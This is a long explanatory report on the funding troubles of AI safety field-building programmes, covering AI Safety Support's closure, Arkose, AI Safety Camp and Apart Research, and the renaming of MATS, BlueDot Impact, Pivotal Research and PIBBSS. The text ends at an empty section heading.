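AI Safety Support ran out of money before the LTFF reached a decision. Its work had been paused for some time when Hepburn announced the pause, and he was still waiting for an answer.

A few weeks earlier, Hepburn had spoken to a private donor who could have funded AI Safety Support for a year. He recalled in a comment on his announcement that the donor hesitated mainly because the LTFF had not decided. The donor assumed that the LTFF had plenty of money and so must have some concern about AI Safety Support that the donor had not heard of. The fund had about one month's spending in reserve around that time.

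This was a reasonable guess, because the LTFF had supported AI Safety Support before and specialised in small projects, so it might well have noticed a problem that a private donor had missed. The funders themselves also often relied on other people's judgement. A former LTFF manager, replying to Bergal's reflections, wrote that the managers had so little time that they relied heavily on their own networks and on other people's impressions of an applicant. According to EA Funds, some managers wanted to give Open Philanthropy's opinions more weight than Open Philanthropy's own evaluator thought necessary.

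But the LTFF could have been slow because it had doubts about AI Safety Support, because its managers were too busy, or because it could not afford the grant. Only the first reason should have put off another donor. If the fund was short of money, the delay was mildly encouraging, because the fund could have rejected applications below its standard and was holding the ones that met it. The donor could not tell which explanation was right and assumed the one that was worst for AI Safety Support.

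Hepburn could not correct the donor because he did not know the reason for the LTFF's delay either. He learnt a few days after his announcement that the fund had been unable to decide because it was low on money, which it could have told him earlier with little effort. He wrote that if he had known this when he met the donor, he could have explained the delay and perhaps helped with both his own shortage and the fund's.

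Hepburn gave this cause himself. The fund's report confirms that the LTFF was holding applications for lack of money, but it does not mention AI Safety Support's. Hepburn also reasoned that his application must have met the fund's normal standard, because otherwise the fund would have rejected it already. He was probably right, but the fund was disorganised enough to leave some doubt. One person who applied in late April 2023 emailed twice over the next four months without a reply, then asked about it publicly under the LTFF's report. Someone from the fund apologised for the delay and the missed emails. Similar disorganisation may have partly caused the delay to AI Safety Support's application.

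The LTFF had some justification for holding applications, since Bergal expected to make several of the grants after the fundraising and an immediate rejection would have ruled that out. But the fund could wait more easily than its applicants, who had salaries to pay. An applicant who knew about the hold could have looked for other funding or taken another job.

The worst of the shortage was over fairly soon. By 13 September the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with Open Philanthropy's match. It could now spend about $550,000 a month, still well below its target of $1 million, but Linch no longer considered it very short of money. EA Funds reported that by 21 December donors had given enough for the LTFF to claim its full share of the match. If lack of money had been the only obstacle, AI Safety Support might have reopened that autumn.

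### Money or exhaustion

Hepburn had written that lack of funding was part of his decision to stop but not the only factor, and that he was not looking for offers. A commenter on the announcement who seemed to know the organisation disagreed, writing that as far as they knew the reason was "100%" lack of funding. They added that AI Safety Support could not easily restart, because unpaid people tend to leave and find something else.

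When another reader asked whether he had burnt out or run out of money, Hepburn said both. He said that even if the LTFF had funded the project in full, he would not have wanted to be running it when it next needed money.

Both accounts accept that AI Safety Support had run out of money and imply that a late grant would not have been enough to restart it. They disagree about what would have happened if the money had come on time. According to the commenter, AI Safety Support would have carried on, whereas on Hepburn's account, by the time he gave up, a grant would have kept it going only until the next application, unless someone else took over. Hepburn is the better source on this point because it concerns what he was willing to do. Lack of money was therefore the trigger, and his unwillingness to go through another funding round was the main reason he did not restart.

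Burnout may not have been a separate cause, since applying for funding may have been what exhausted Hepburn. In *Uncommon career advice*, a collection of notes he later published on the EA Forum, he wrote almost entirely about applying. Waiting for a decision had often kept him awake at night, though he knew the grantmaker was probably overwhelmed too. He worried about when he could politely send another email to someone who was deciding whether he would keep his job. At some point he had given up without realising it. He described not wanting to be an applicant again as "a core part" of his decision to close.

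He minded the uncertainty more than the length of the wait. He would rather expect an answer in 90 days and get it in 85 than expect it in 30 and get it in 35. Average response times did not help, because an applicant who had waited five days longer than the average still could not tell whether the decision was late. He had probably applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund more often than to the LTFF, mostly because it had deadlines. It turned him down in one round, but he could see which projects it had chosen, thought many of them were excellent and took the refusal well.

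Hepburn's next steps also suggest that he was tired of seeking grants rather than of the field. He planned to set up a research organisation in the United Kingdom and had a new project, Ashgro. He said little about being overworked at AI Safety Support, and even moderating the online community had not been much of a burden. The evidence therefore suggests that burnout was mostly an effect of the grant cycle. However, it comes from one person, who wrote that he had put off describing these experiences because they were painful and he expected to end up ranting. Someone who has just lost a project to a slow funder may remember the waiting more clearly than other reasons for being tired.

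This kind of exhaustion can last longer than the funding shortage that caused it. At FHI, if the university's restrictions wore out an administrator, that person could leave and the university could appoint a replacement, even if an inadequate one. AI Safety Support depended much more on one person's willingness to keep raising money. By September the LTFF could make more grants, but Hepburn had already told readers that funding would not help.

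After Hepburn announced the closure, several people told him about similar experiences. Some had received LTFF grants more than once but disliked applying so much that they did not apply again, and left either their projects or the field. One had drafted a post about it but did not feel comfortable publishing it. If these cases are typical, the LTFF's records would not show the problem, because people who never reapply are not counted as refusals. But people with complaints had more reason to contact Hepburn, and he admitted that he was hearing many more bad experiences because he had announced the closure.

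### What survived

AI Safety Support Ltd, the Australian charity behind the organisation, continued to support several other projects. It could do so because they had their own staff and raised their own money, so they needed the charity mainly to handle grants. Hepburn expected the closure to affect none of them.

The AI Alignment Slack also stayed open, though Hepburn hoped that someone else would take responsibility for it. His new project, Ashgro, offers fiscal sponsorship to AI safety organisations, which continues part of AI Safety Support's work under another name. One reader hoped that AI Safety Quest, a volunteer network, would take over several of AI Safety Support's main duties as growing public awareness of AI brought in many more people who wanted to help. Volunteers don't need grants to pay their salaries, so the network avoids the problem that AI Safety Support could not overcome,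 but they have less time to give and less reason to stay.

Before it closed, the organisation had hoped to arrange sponsorship of United Kingdom work visas over the next year or two. One person who had been counting on this wrote that the closure might affect their decision to move there.

### How the LTFF responded

Bergal took a fair share of the blame for the LTFF's delays and apologised to applicants, especially those the fund had misled about its speed. The application form had warned that the fund "may or may not" be able to answer urgent requests in time. She replaced this with a clearer statement that the fund was short of staff and might miss an applicant's deadline, and encouraged people with urgent requests to apply elsewhere as well. This would have helped someone in Hepburn's position a little, but he still would not have known whether his application was waiting to be read or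 waiting for funding.

The fund was also slow to correct its promise to answer within eight weeks, which was still on its website in September 2023. That month, Linch and his colleagues answered questions from the public, and he estimated that a decision took about a month in the median case and two months on average. When a reader pointed out the eight-week promise, Linch apologised and said he would fix it. He also admitted that the shortage was probably making the delays worse, because the managers were holding applications or trying to pass them to other funders, and he was prioritising fundraising over quick replies.

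One of the LTFF's managers thought the criticism unfair, since the volume of grants had risen about fivefold in the past year or two. Applications rose less, from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in 2023, according to the fund's published figures. An experienced fundraiser for ordinary charities thought two months was faster than at least 80 percent of institutional funders. This is a fair defence of the LTFF's speed, but many of those charities would have had larger reserves than AI Safety Support. It also does not answer Hepburn's complaint, which was mostly about not knowing when a decision would come.

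Hepburn wanted funders to set a firm date for each decision and keep to it, even if this made the average wait longer. If he applied again, he would set his own deadline and withdraw the application the day after it passed. He also proposed that a fund hold fixed rounds, accepting applications and donations over the same 90 days and then dividing a known budget among a known group of applicants. It would then publish the total requested and the total granted, so that rejected applicants and donors could see when the problem was lack of money.

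A grantmaker replied to Hepburn that fixed rounds would be too slow for some of the most valuable grants, which need an answer very quickly. Some applications also take much longer to assess than others, so in a fixed round simple ones would wait unnecessarily and difficult ones might be refused because time had run out. Hepburn agreed that people sometimes needed money fast, and had been glad to get it fast himself. But he thought separate funds should serve them, because applicants could not know what to expect from a fund that used one form for every need.

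The LTFF still had roughly $3.7 million when it closed in August 2026, so money was not the problem this time. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the managers wanted to work on other things, that many more funders now supported AI safety, and that some of the grants they most wanted to make were legally awkward for the charity that housed the fund. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time team. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page, the new fund typically gives between $10,000 and $150,000 and, like the LTFF, accepts applications at any time.

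EA Funds planned to use up to three-quarters of the remaining money for grants chosen by the old managers, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform with funding rounds planned about every three months. The LTFF had sent the platform almost all the open applications it had permission to share. EA Funds promised to tell applicants directly if it passed their applications to another funder.

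## Arkose, AI Safety Camp and Apart Research: three programmes short of money after 2023

The funding shortage that stopped AI Safety Support had eased by the end of 2023, but programmes for newcomers still struggled for money. Arkose, which introduced experienced machine learning researchers to AI safety, closed in 2025. AI Safety Camp warned in January 2024 that it might have to stop, and Apart Research, which runs weekend research competitions, made an urgent public appeal for funds in 2025. Both kept going.

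### Arkose's calls with experienced researchers

Vael Gates, a former postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, founded Arkose, and Victoria Brook later took over as executive director. Arkose looked for professors, research engineers and other mid-career specialists, many of whom had never considered working on AI safety, while most entry programmes recruit students or people who already want to work in the field. Because these specialists already knew how to do research, Arkose hoped they could contribute quickly and perhaps lead projects.

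Arkose found many of the people it spoke to through their papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the leading machine learning conferences. Each week it emailed 200 to 500 people, inviting them to book a call, and about 2.3 percent responded. Between December 2023 and June 2025 it talked to 311 people, 179 of whom had come through these emails. Most of the others already knew more about the field and came from programmes such as MATS or applied on their own. In an appeal on Manifund, Arkose estimated that 46 percent of the people it reached by email had known nothing about AI safety before the call and another 25 percent had heard only vague arguments.

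Arkose's calls lasted 37 minutes on average. The adviser explained why advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, suggested safety research close to the person's subject, and went through suitable grants, jobs and courses. Professors often needed to hear that this was a serious field, with papers at top conferences and money for research. 4 percent of people had a second or third call. After their calls, 114 people set goals, which Arkose later checked. Arkose could also introduce people to any of the 41 experts on its list.

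In an earlier appeal, Arkose put its running costs at $25,000 a month and the cost of a call at about $1,000, assuming 300 calls a year. It actually held 311 calls in 19 months, or about $1,500 per call if its monthly costs stayed the same throughout. MATS spent far more, $35,000 per scholar, but each scholar received much more than one conversation.

### What the 78 percent means

Arkose's main evidence of its value was a survey taken immediately after people's first call. Of the 311 people, 52 percent (about 162) answered, and 78 percent of those (about 126) said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. The true share among all 311 would be 41 percent if the call helped nobody who didn't answer, and 78 percent if it helped them as often as those who did. It is likely somewhere in between, because people who enjoy a conversation are probably more willing to fill in a form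 about it.

Even 41 percent would be a good result for a half-hour call with a stranger, but people were guessing right after the call what they would do next, and some were probably being polite. The acceleration they reported was also modest. After 223 calls, Arkose had answers from 115 people, and the most common estimate, given by 42 of them, was a gain of one to three months. Three people reported a change of direction too large to measure in months. Arkose wanted to reach researchers who might otherwise never have come across AI safety, but a gain of one to three months suggests someone who was already moving towards the field.

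Arkose sent a second form six months after each call, which was a better test. It had received 12 replies by the time of the earlier appeal. Five people had applied for jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. Arkose did not publish individual successes, to protect privacy, so a funder who distrusted the first survey had few public results to consider. It did offer potential donors summaries of particularly good and bad calls.

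### Why Arkose closed

Most of Arkose's money came from a $683,000 grant that the Survival and Flourishing Fund made in mid-2023, which Arkose expected to last until May or June 2025. In its earlier appeal, Arkose asked for at least $75,000, enough for three months to look for more, and listed several ways it could fail. It might run out of suitable people to email. The response rate had fallen from 2.9 to 1.7 percent since Brook took over, partly because Arkose had written to the most promising researchers first. Brook also worked on British time, so Americans could only book calls in their mornings. AI safety might not need more researchers. The idea might also not meet funders' standards even if Arkose carried it out well, because changing subject in mid-career is difficult and a single call is not much help.

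In its last funding appeal, Arkose reported that several funders had told it that it nearly met their standards. It needed another $200,000 to continue for a year and expected to close within weeks if it couldn't raise the money. One person offered $8,000 on condition that the total came close to the target. Arkose later withdrew the request.

Arkose then announced that it was closing for lack of money. Over the previous year it had applied to all the major funders interested in bringing people into AI safety, and to several minor ones. It could have redesigned its work to suit them, but it had little money left and had received "little to no feedback", so the staff decided to do other things. The lack of feedback seems at odds with the earlier claim that several funders had called Arkose a near miss, but both could be true if those funders didn't explain what was missing.

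When a reader asked why funders had not been persuaded, Arkose guessed that they might fear a bad call could make a senior researcher less interested in AI safety. None of the funders seems to have explained its decision publicly. Lack of money is a stated cause, and the failed appeal gives it some support, but the reason for the lack of money is unknown.

### AI Safety Camp's repeated appeals

AI Safety Camp had less money than Arkose for most of this period. After FTX collapsed, AI Safety Camp froze $255,000 of its funds in case FTX's creditors demanded the money back. On 24 January 2024, with 130 participants already working on 26 projects, its volunteer organisers warned that they could not run another edition unpaid because they had no savings left. One private donor had given €5,000. Five others had offered $7,000 through Manifund, but would get their money back unless AI Safety Camp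 raised another $21,000.

The warning seems to have worked. Manifund extended the deadline by two weeks, and the camp eventually raised $65,500 there, slightly more than its cheapest budget of $58,000. Ellen's *11th edition of AI Safety Camp* also lists $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 in preliminary grants from advisers to the Survival and Flourishing Fund as income for the year. The fund made no main grant. One adviser said they were "a big believer in this project", but the fund explained that it had about 100 projects to consider and that money was tight.

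Former participants were among the donors. The €5,000 came from Lucius Bushnaq, who had attended two years earlier and was now at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, continuing the research he had begun at the camp. He thought he might never have entered the field without the camp, and was astonished that it could not get funding. According to a discussion of *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, six former participants worked at Apollo, including both of its founders.

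The tenth AI Safety Camp cost $189,000, including $110,000 for three organisers' salaries and $76,000 for stipends. To save money, the camp offered stipends only to project leaders and to participants from low-income countries. It received 405 applications, 65 percent more than the year before.

Ellen was appealing for money again by 21 January 2025, the date of *We don't want to post again* (Remmelt, 2025). This time the goal was $300,000, and the camp raised $45,115. With money left over from earlier editions, that was enough to pay Ellen and Robert Kralisch about $30,500 each and run a smaller programme, but not to pay a third organiser or give everyone a stipend. Linda Linsefors, who had started the camp, stopped organising it and went back to research. The eleventh edition was due to run from January to April 2026 with 27 projects, according to Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's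 *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*.

Larger support came in 2025. Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp* records $90,000 from Jaan Tallinn, who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, plus up to $110,000 to match other people's donations. The money went through Ashgro, the fiscal sponsor that Hepburn worked on after closing AI Safety Support. Two years after its warning, the camp was still raising money for one edition at a time. In early 2026 Ellen was raising up to $126,000 for the basic costs of a twelfth edition and another $54,000 so that the camp could plan further ahead.

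### Apart Research's campaign

Apart Research looks for talented people through weekend hackathons, in which teams tackle a research problem. It then helps some of them develop their work, and offers a fellowship. By mid-2025 it had eight full-time staff. It asked the public for $954,800, about a year's costs, and warned that without enough money it might have to disband the team.

A former hackathon participant who had donated about $300 the previous December wrote a forum post called *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, asking whether a large funder had withdrawn. Apart replied that its trouble followed a refusal from the LTFF. It had expected the fund to renew its support because it had exceeded the requirements of its last grant. Apart said that the fund manager who assessed its application ranked it second among all those they had handled, but that the LTFF was short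 of money and turned it down because the request was too large. Open Philanthropy had not withdrawn any money, and the few smaller grants it had made over the years were a minority of Apart's income.

Apart Research blamed itself for some of its funding shortage. It had not followed its funders' finances closely enough. Its income had risen every year from 2022 to 2024, and it had hired staff assuming this would continue. It had also spent too little time in San Francisco and London, where it could have met funders and answered their doubts before they made their funding decisions. Companies and foundations were fairly willing to pay for specific research projects, but Apart could not use that money for its general work with newcomers.

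The campaign closed in July 2025 with $619,921, according to Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research*. That would cover nearly eight months of Apart's planned spending. Apart had intended to reduce its budget if it missed the goal, but it does not seem to have published a list of what it cut. That November it said it was operating at capacity and asked for donations to accept more of its qualified applicants. It had survived the immediate crisis, but that is weak evidence about its finances a year later.

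### Why two of them survived

| Programme | Sought | Raised or offered | Last known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkose, final appeal | $200,000 minimum | $8,000, conditional | Closed in 2025 |
| AI Safety Camp, 11th edition | $15,000 to $300,000 | $45,115 | Raising money for a 12th edition in early 2026 |
| Apart Research, 2025 campaign | $954,800, with a $10,000 minimum | $619,921 | Operating at capacity in November 2025 |

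Cost per person, reserves and public appeals do not explain these outcomes. Linsefors put the camp's cost at $600 to $3,000 per person, and Arkose's was $1,500. Arkose had a grant that lasted about two years, while the camp nearly ran out of money more than once. All three programmes made public appeals.

The smallest amount that each programme could use probably mattered more. With $15,000, the camp's organisers could support ten projects and wait for a better year. Linsefors calculated that stipends would make up 76 percent of the fully funded budget, so the camp could cut most of its spending and still continue. Its project leaders supervised the newcomers, and the organisers had shown that they would work unpaid. Arkose spent its money on a small staff, and Brook had to know the research well enough to discuss it with a professor. Arkose might have continued with a few calls a week, but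 it had told donors that it wanted only enough money to run for a year at its current size.

Arkose also had fewer likely donors among the people it had helped. AI Safety Camp participants spent about three months on a project, and some later took salaried jobs in the field and remembered how they had started. Apart could ask its hackathon participants for money. It was surprised by how much donors cared about personal stories, and put 36 testimonials on its donation page. Most of the people Arkose helped had talked to it only once, for about half an hour. They may have earned more than the camp's alumni, but they had less reason to feel indebted to the programme.

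Relying on volunteers has drawbacks too. Ellen considered the third and fourth camps, both run on very little money, the worst in quality. He was burnt out during the third, and the pandemic forced the fourth online at short notice. Low pay may also make it harder to keep experienced organisers. When Linsefors stepped back, Austin Chen, who had approved an earlier appeal on Manifund's behalf, saw a possible vicious circle in which organisers leave for lack of funding and funders then refuse because the organisers have left. He gave $1,000, but her departure was one of his reasons for not giving much more.

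### Why funders said no

Funders rarely publish their reasons for refusing a particular programme, but AI Safety Camp has received more explanation than most. The LTFF's evaluator judged the 2023 virtual camp mainly on its planned people and projects. Very few of them interested him, and he thought the project leaders were much weaker than in earlier years. He considered funding only the few teams he liked, then recommended against funding the camp. The achievements of earlier participants did not persuade him because the camp had since changed its format and its project leaders.

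The organisers gave several reasons why Open Philanthropy did not fund the camp. They had mostly not applied, because its programmes funded university courses or young people selected for exceptional talent, and the camp fitted neither category. In early 2023 they did ask it to replace their frozen FTX money, but it refused. In the discussion of *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, Ellen added that he had criticised Open Philanthropy online for supporting AI companies, and that he and Linsefors would not change their research subjects to please a funder, though he had heard of another organisation doing so. These explanations are the organisers' guesses, and Open Philanthropy does not seem to have commented on them.

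When Open Philanthropy handed funding for university AI safety groups to Kairos, it explained that it liked to move its small grant programmes elsewhere when another organisation could run them well. This may use its staff efficiently, but small programmes that have no suitable intermediary can end up without funding.

The Field Building Blog's *Why AI Safety Camp struggles with fundraising*, written by a former participant who thought highly of the camp's results, set out donors' possible objections. The camp hosted both technical research and campaigns to stop AI development, and donors could not easily fund one without the other. Some of Ellen's public statements made it awkward for a cautious funder to pay his salary. Weak projects also discouraged the best researchers from leading projects at the camp. SPAR, another part-time programme, had managed without stipends, so the camp could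 probably make better use of its stipend money by spending it on organisers.

The organisers had answers to some of this. Ellen did not want the camp to split into factions that each raised money for themselves, and said every organiser spent at least half their time on work for the whole programme. Linsefors accepted a wide range of projects because she believed the solution to AI alignment might be something nobody had thought of yet. Both positions are reasonable, but a funder who disagrees with them could legitimately choose to support something else.

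A critic of the 2024 warning thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that funders had a good reason to refuse the camp money, since MATS had improved and the best newcomers now had more prestigious places to go. He found only two papers from 2022 or later on the camp's fundraising page, and neither had reached the main programme of a top conference. He also thought that a few researchers produce most of the valuable work, so the number of people who enter the field is a poor measure of a programme.

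In the discussion of AI Safety Camp's warning, Linsefors replied that MATS could take only a small number of people and must sometimes reject the wrong ones. Some people had gone from the camp to MATS, which suggested that the camp found talent MATS had not yet recognised. She also thought papers were a bad test, because the camp existed mainly to teach people through projects. Arb Research, which the camp had paid to evaluate it, estimated at first that the camp produced one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000. One of Arb's staff had attended early camps, though its main evaluator had no connection with them. Even if accurate, the figure would not answer the critic's question, because it counts every new researcher equally and does not show how many would have entered the field anyway.

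A funder can sensibly refuse a renewal even when a programme does some good. It could believe that Arkose's calls helped people but expect the same money to do more at MATS or a new project. A closure also frees staff in a field that has trouble finding organisers. The case for refusal is strongest for Arkose, because all the major funders it approached turned it down, and several independent judges are less likely to be wrong than one.

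But these judges may not have been independent. The Field Building Blog's author had met dozens of people who liked AI Safety Camp, but thought somewhat less of it because nobody funded it and the author did not know why. If funders reason in the same way, several refusals may be little more informative than one. Hepburn had lost a private donor through a similar guess about the LTFF. However, a commenter on Apart's appeal said that several funders willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy had considered CAIP, an AI policy group that had also run out of money, and had refused it for their own reasons.

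Funders also have limited knowledge of what they judge. When EA Funds announced that the LTFF was closing, it acknowledged that grantmakers seldom understand an area deeply without many years of experience in it, which makes it hard for them to back promising ideas that others have overlooked. Apart made a similar point, noting that many investors had turned down Airbnb and Amazon. That comparison proves little, since investors also turned down many companies that deserved rejection. Apart's own case is better evidence, if its account is right, because the LTFF thought well of its application but refused it for lack of money.

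An organisation in Arkose's position would have had more places to apply a year later. By August 2026 Lightcone Commons alone expected to give away between $15 million and $25 million in its first round. Its applicants can reach several funders at once, which should save small programmes some work on applications. The funders choose which evaluators to trust, and if most choose the same ones, a programme could still lose nearly all its support because of one person's doubts.

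## Programmes that continued under another name, host or purpose

AI Safety Camp and Apart Research survived under their original names. Four other programmes also continued, but they can appear to have ended because their original names have disappeared or now cover only part of the work. SERI MATS separated from the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and became MATS. The AGI Safety Fundamentals course, which grew out of a student group in Cambridge, became the core of BlueDot Impact. The Swiss summer fellowship CHERI moved to London and became the Pivotal Research Fellowship, and the organisation behind the PIBBSS fellowship renamed itself Principles of Intelligence. All four were still recruiting newcomers in 2026, and there is no sign that any of them changed identity because it had run out of money.

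### From SERI MATS to MATS

In late 2021 the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) piloted ML Alignment Theory Scholars (MATS), a programme for people who had finished an introductory reading group and wanted to start research. The organisers used "alignment theory" to mean reasoning from first principles instead of running experiments. They asked discussion leaders on the Cambridge course to recommend promising participants, and paid those they chose to spend ten hours a week for six weeks reading about alignment and explaining an earlier piece of research. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher and the only mentor, set the reading and decided who would continue to two months of research.

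Ryan Kidd was one of five people in the MATS pilot. He told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that he met the organisers in Berkeley, gave them advice and was invited to help run the next round. Oliver Zhang, one of the founders, soon left to start the Center for AI Safety with the researcher Dan Hendrycks, and another founder stayed for one more programme. Christian Smith joined Kidd shortly afterwards, and the two have led MATS ever since. MATS now describes both as co-founders, although neither was in charge during the pilot.

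The programme's legal move to its own nonprofit took several steps, and Open Philanthropy, its main funder, paid for each of them. Although the programme carried SERI's name, Open Philanthropy gave $195,000 for the first round to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that helped with the programme's finances. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* records $1,008,127 more for the second cohort, and BERI received $2,047,268 for the third. For the fourth, in summer 2023, Open Philanthropy made one grant to BERI and another to AI Safety Support. When it next funded BERI's work on MATS, it named AI Safety Support as BERI's partner and no longer mentioned SERI. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records a June 2024 grant of $3,382,029 to MATS Research, the programme's own nonprofit.

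The organisers dropped SERI's name during 2023. The call for applications due by 7 May still used it (SERI MATS, 2023), but *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) called the programme "MATS, formerly SERI MATS". The organisers do not seem to have explained the change. One likely reason, though only an inference, is that the programme had few remaining ties to Stanford: its founders had left, its scholars worked in Berkeley, and BERI and AI Safety Support received its largest grants.

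MATS's research had changed more than its name suggests. Rocket and colleagues report that about a third of the final projects in summer 2023 tested or demonstrated the behaviour of AI systems, and another fifth studied the inner workings of neural networks. The following winter, 52 percent of scholars' presentations involved interpretability, according to MATS's report. MATS planned to reduce that share and to support mentors in AI governance. It later added security as a subject. According to Kidd, the letters now stand for "Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security", which drops "theory", the programme's original subject.

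SERI had chosen participants on recommendations from a single course, but MATS received 461 applications for summer 2023 and accepted about 15 percent of the applicants for a month of remote training. Thirteen percent of the scholars had a doctorate, and 30 percent were students. By the time Kidd was raising money for 2026, MATS was supporting 100 fellows twice a year. It was still a mentored research programme for people entering the field, but it was much larger and covered far more kinds of research.

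### From Cambridge reading groups to BlueDot Impact

The course that supplied MATS's first scholars began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. According to BlueDot Impact, a handful of people at that time wanted to work on AI safety but could find no course or career path, and the important arguments were scattered across the internet. Jamie Bernardi, one of the founders, had planned to continue his own research while running the courses, but he explained in *Jamie Bernardi since St John's*, an article for his old college, that demand grew so sharply that the courses took over. He and his colleagues founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022 with a seed grant from a philanthropic foundation he did not name.

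The founders of BlueDot Impact announced that they had created a new organisation "so that we could focus solely on the courses". Most of them had run earlier rounds, so the programme did not need new teachers or organisers when it left the student group. They had already spent several months working with teaching experts, standardising how they designed courses and looking for opportunities that participants could pursue afterwards. Their stated reason is unusually clear, and Bernardi's account of rising demand makes it more convincing, though he was also a founder.

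The same team had also run a course on alternative proteins, such as meat substitutes, a subject BlueDot does not now list. BlueDot expanded into AI governance and biosecurity in 2023. Soroush, in *Getting started in AI safety alignment w/ Jamie Bernardi*, credits two people outside the organisation, Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, and the Cambridge professor David Krueger, with helping to create the AI safety courses.

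As a new organisation, BlueDot Impact could teach far more people than a reading group. Its *About us* page reports 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. By 2026 it had 20 staff and had trained over 10,000 people and raised $71 million. Its headquarters had moved from Cambridge to London and then to San Francisco.

BlueDot Impact's biggest change of purpose came after it had settled on its name, when it concluded that training people was not enough and began paying for career changes and helping people find jobs or start organisations. It has awarded $12.6 million in grants and now also runs in-person programmes. It still runs online discussion groups like those in the 2021 course, but it now also decides which of its former students to fund, which gives it much more influence over their careers.

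### From CHERI to Pivotal Research

The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) ran three summer fellowships before changing its name to Pivotal Research. Pivotal Research (2024) explained that the old name no longer fit because the organisation did not work only in Switzerland, and announced that the fourth fellowship would take place in London from 1 July to 30 August. Naomi Nederlof, CHERI's director, became an adviser. Tobias Häberli, its programme director, became co-director with Tilman Räuker, who had managed technical AI safety research at ERA, another fellowship provider.

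A reader asked why the fellowship was moving when London already had similar programmes and mainland Europe had fewer. Pivotal Research replied that it was moving only the fellowship, mainly because Switzerland's network of people working on global catastrophic risks was small. Its staff had learnt that a fellowship alone was a poor way to build such a network, because it lasted only part of the year and few fellows stayed afterwards. They were less worried about finding mentors, since they expected most mentoring to take place online. They agreed that having programmes in more places was valuable, and were considering future projects outside the established centres.

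Pivotal's fellows would work at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office that Kidd and Smith of MATS had co-founded. They could have lunch and dinner there on weekdays and meet people from several AI safety organisations. Working there was probably better for most fellows than working in Switzerland, but the move left mainland Europe with one fewer programme. Pivotal offered a £5,000 stipend and help with travel and accommodation, which made the move easier for applicants who could not otherwise afford London.

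Pivotal kept its main known funder when it changed its name from CHERI. Open Philanthropy had given CHERI $286,500 for its summer fellowship, and Open Philanthropy's *Pivotal Research Summer Research Fellowship 2024* records another CHF 354,860 (about $395,600) after the change. In both cases the money was for students researching global catastrophic risks.

The 2024 fellowship covered technical AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity, and particularly welcomed people with little experience. The seventh cohort, which ran from February to April 2026, was more specialised. Pivotal Research (2025) advertised nine weeks of research on the safety and governance of the most advanced AI systems, though the mentors still included people from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. A list of posts by Tilman (Räuker) includes one announcing the launch of a separate Frontier Biodefense Fellowship. The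 new name in 2024 therefore reflected a change of location, and the subject narrowed later. The basic format of nine weeks with a mentor and a research manager stayed much the same.

### From PIBBSS to Principles of Intelligence

Since 2022, PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) has run a fellowship for researchers in subjects such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and economics, who spend about three months applying their knowledge to AI safety. The organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but has kept the old name for the fellowship.

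PIBBSS was still using that name in January 2025, when it was taking applications for that summer. Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* lists it under its full name as the recipient of $1,686,290 from Open Philanthropy in May. By the time it advertised three opportunities with deadlines in January 2026, it was calling itself Principles of Intelligence, "formerly PIBBSS". It does not seem to have published a reason for the change. The Alignment Forum's *PIBBSS* page lists an announcement of a new executive team and board from before the new name appeared, but nothing except this order connects the two changes.

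The shorter name may suit an organisation with a wider range of work. One of the opportunities was a set of two-year postdoctoral posts at the Fields Institute in Toronto on the mathematics of interpretability, which has no obvious connection with biological or social systems. But the work had already broadened under the old name. When PIBBSS (2024) sought funding for its research affiliates, it cited a paper on the internal structure of transformers and a study of how tort law (the law of compensation for harm) could reduce catastrophic risk from AI.

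The fellowship itself has changed less. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on 2024 says fellows had become more senior and were producing more complete research, and the fellowship still mainly seeks people who have a doctorate or are well on their way to one. PIBBSS (2026) counted over 73 alumni. It planned its first winter fellowship for about 20 researchers in Cape Town from November 2026, with housing and $3,000 a month. Most other entry programmes are in Berkeley or London, so this was a small move away from the usual locations, unlike Pivotal's.

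### What changed and what stayed the same

| | MATS | BlueDot Impact | Pivotal Research | Principles of Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal host | SERI, with BERI receiving grants; later its own nonprofit | Cambridge student group; later its own nonprofit | CHERI under a new name | PIBBSS under a new name |
| Known funder | Open Philanthropy throughout | Unnamed foundation at founding; $71 million raised by 2026 | Open Philanthropy before and after | Open Philanthropy before; later funding not published |
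| Staff | Founders left and a participant took over | Mostly the same team | One co-director from CHERI, one from ERA | New leaders before the change of name |
| Participants sought | Recommended students of one course; later open applications | Cambridge readers; later people anywhere considering a career change | Newcomers before and after | Researchers from other disciplines before and after |
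| Content | Alignment theory; later interpretability, governance and security | AI safety and alternative proteins; later AI governance and biosecurity | Several catastrophic risks; later mainly AI | Links between natural intelligence and AI; later more mathematics |

MATS and BlueDot both changed host, each leaving a university-based group to become an independent organisation. CHERI and PIBBSS appear to have remained the same organisations under new names. None of the four new names marked a sharp break in purpose. MATS and BlueDot changed a great deal, but gradually, and BlueDot moved into grants without changing its name. Following an old programme's staff and participants is therefore a better way to tell whether it still exists than looking for its name.

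Two programmes also chose names that other projects already used. BlueDot Impact knew before it launched that a biosecurity project was called BlueDot, and one person who worked with both was annoyed. When Pivotal announced its name, a reader pointed out that another Pivotal ran a contest. A newcomer searching for either programme could easily have found the wrong one.

### Funders and hosts that hand programmes over

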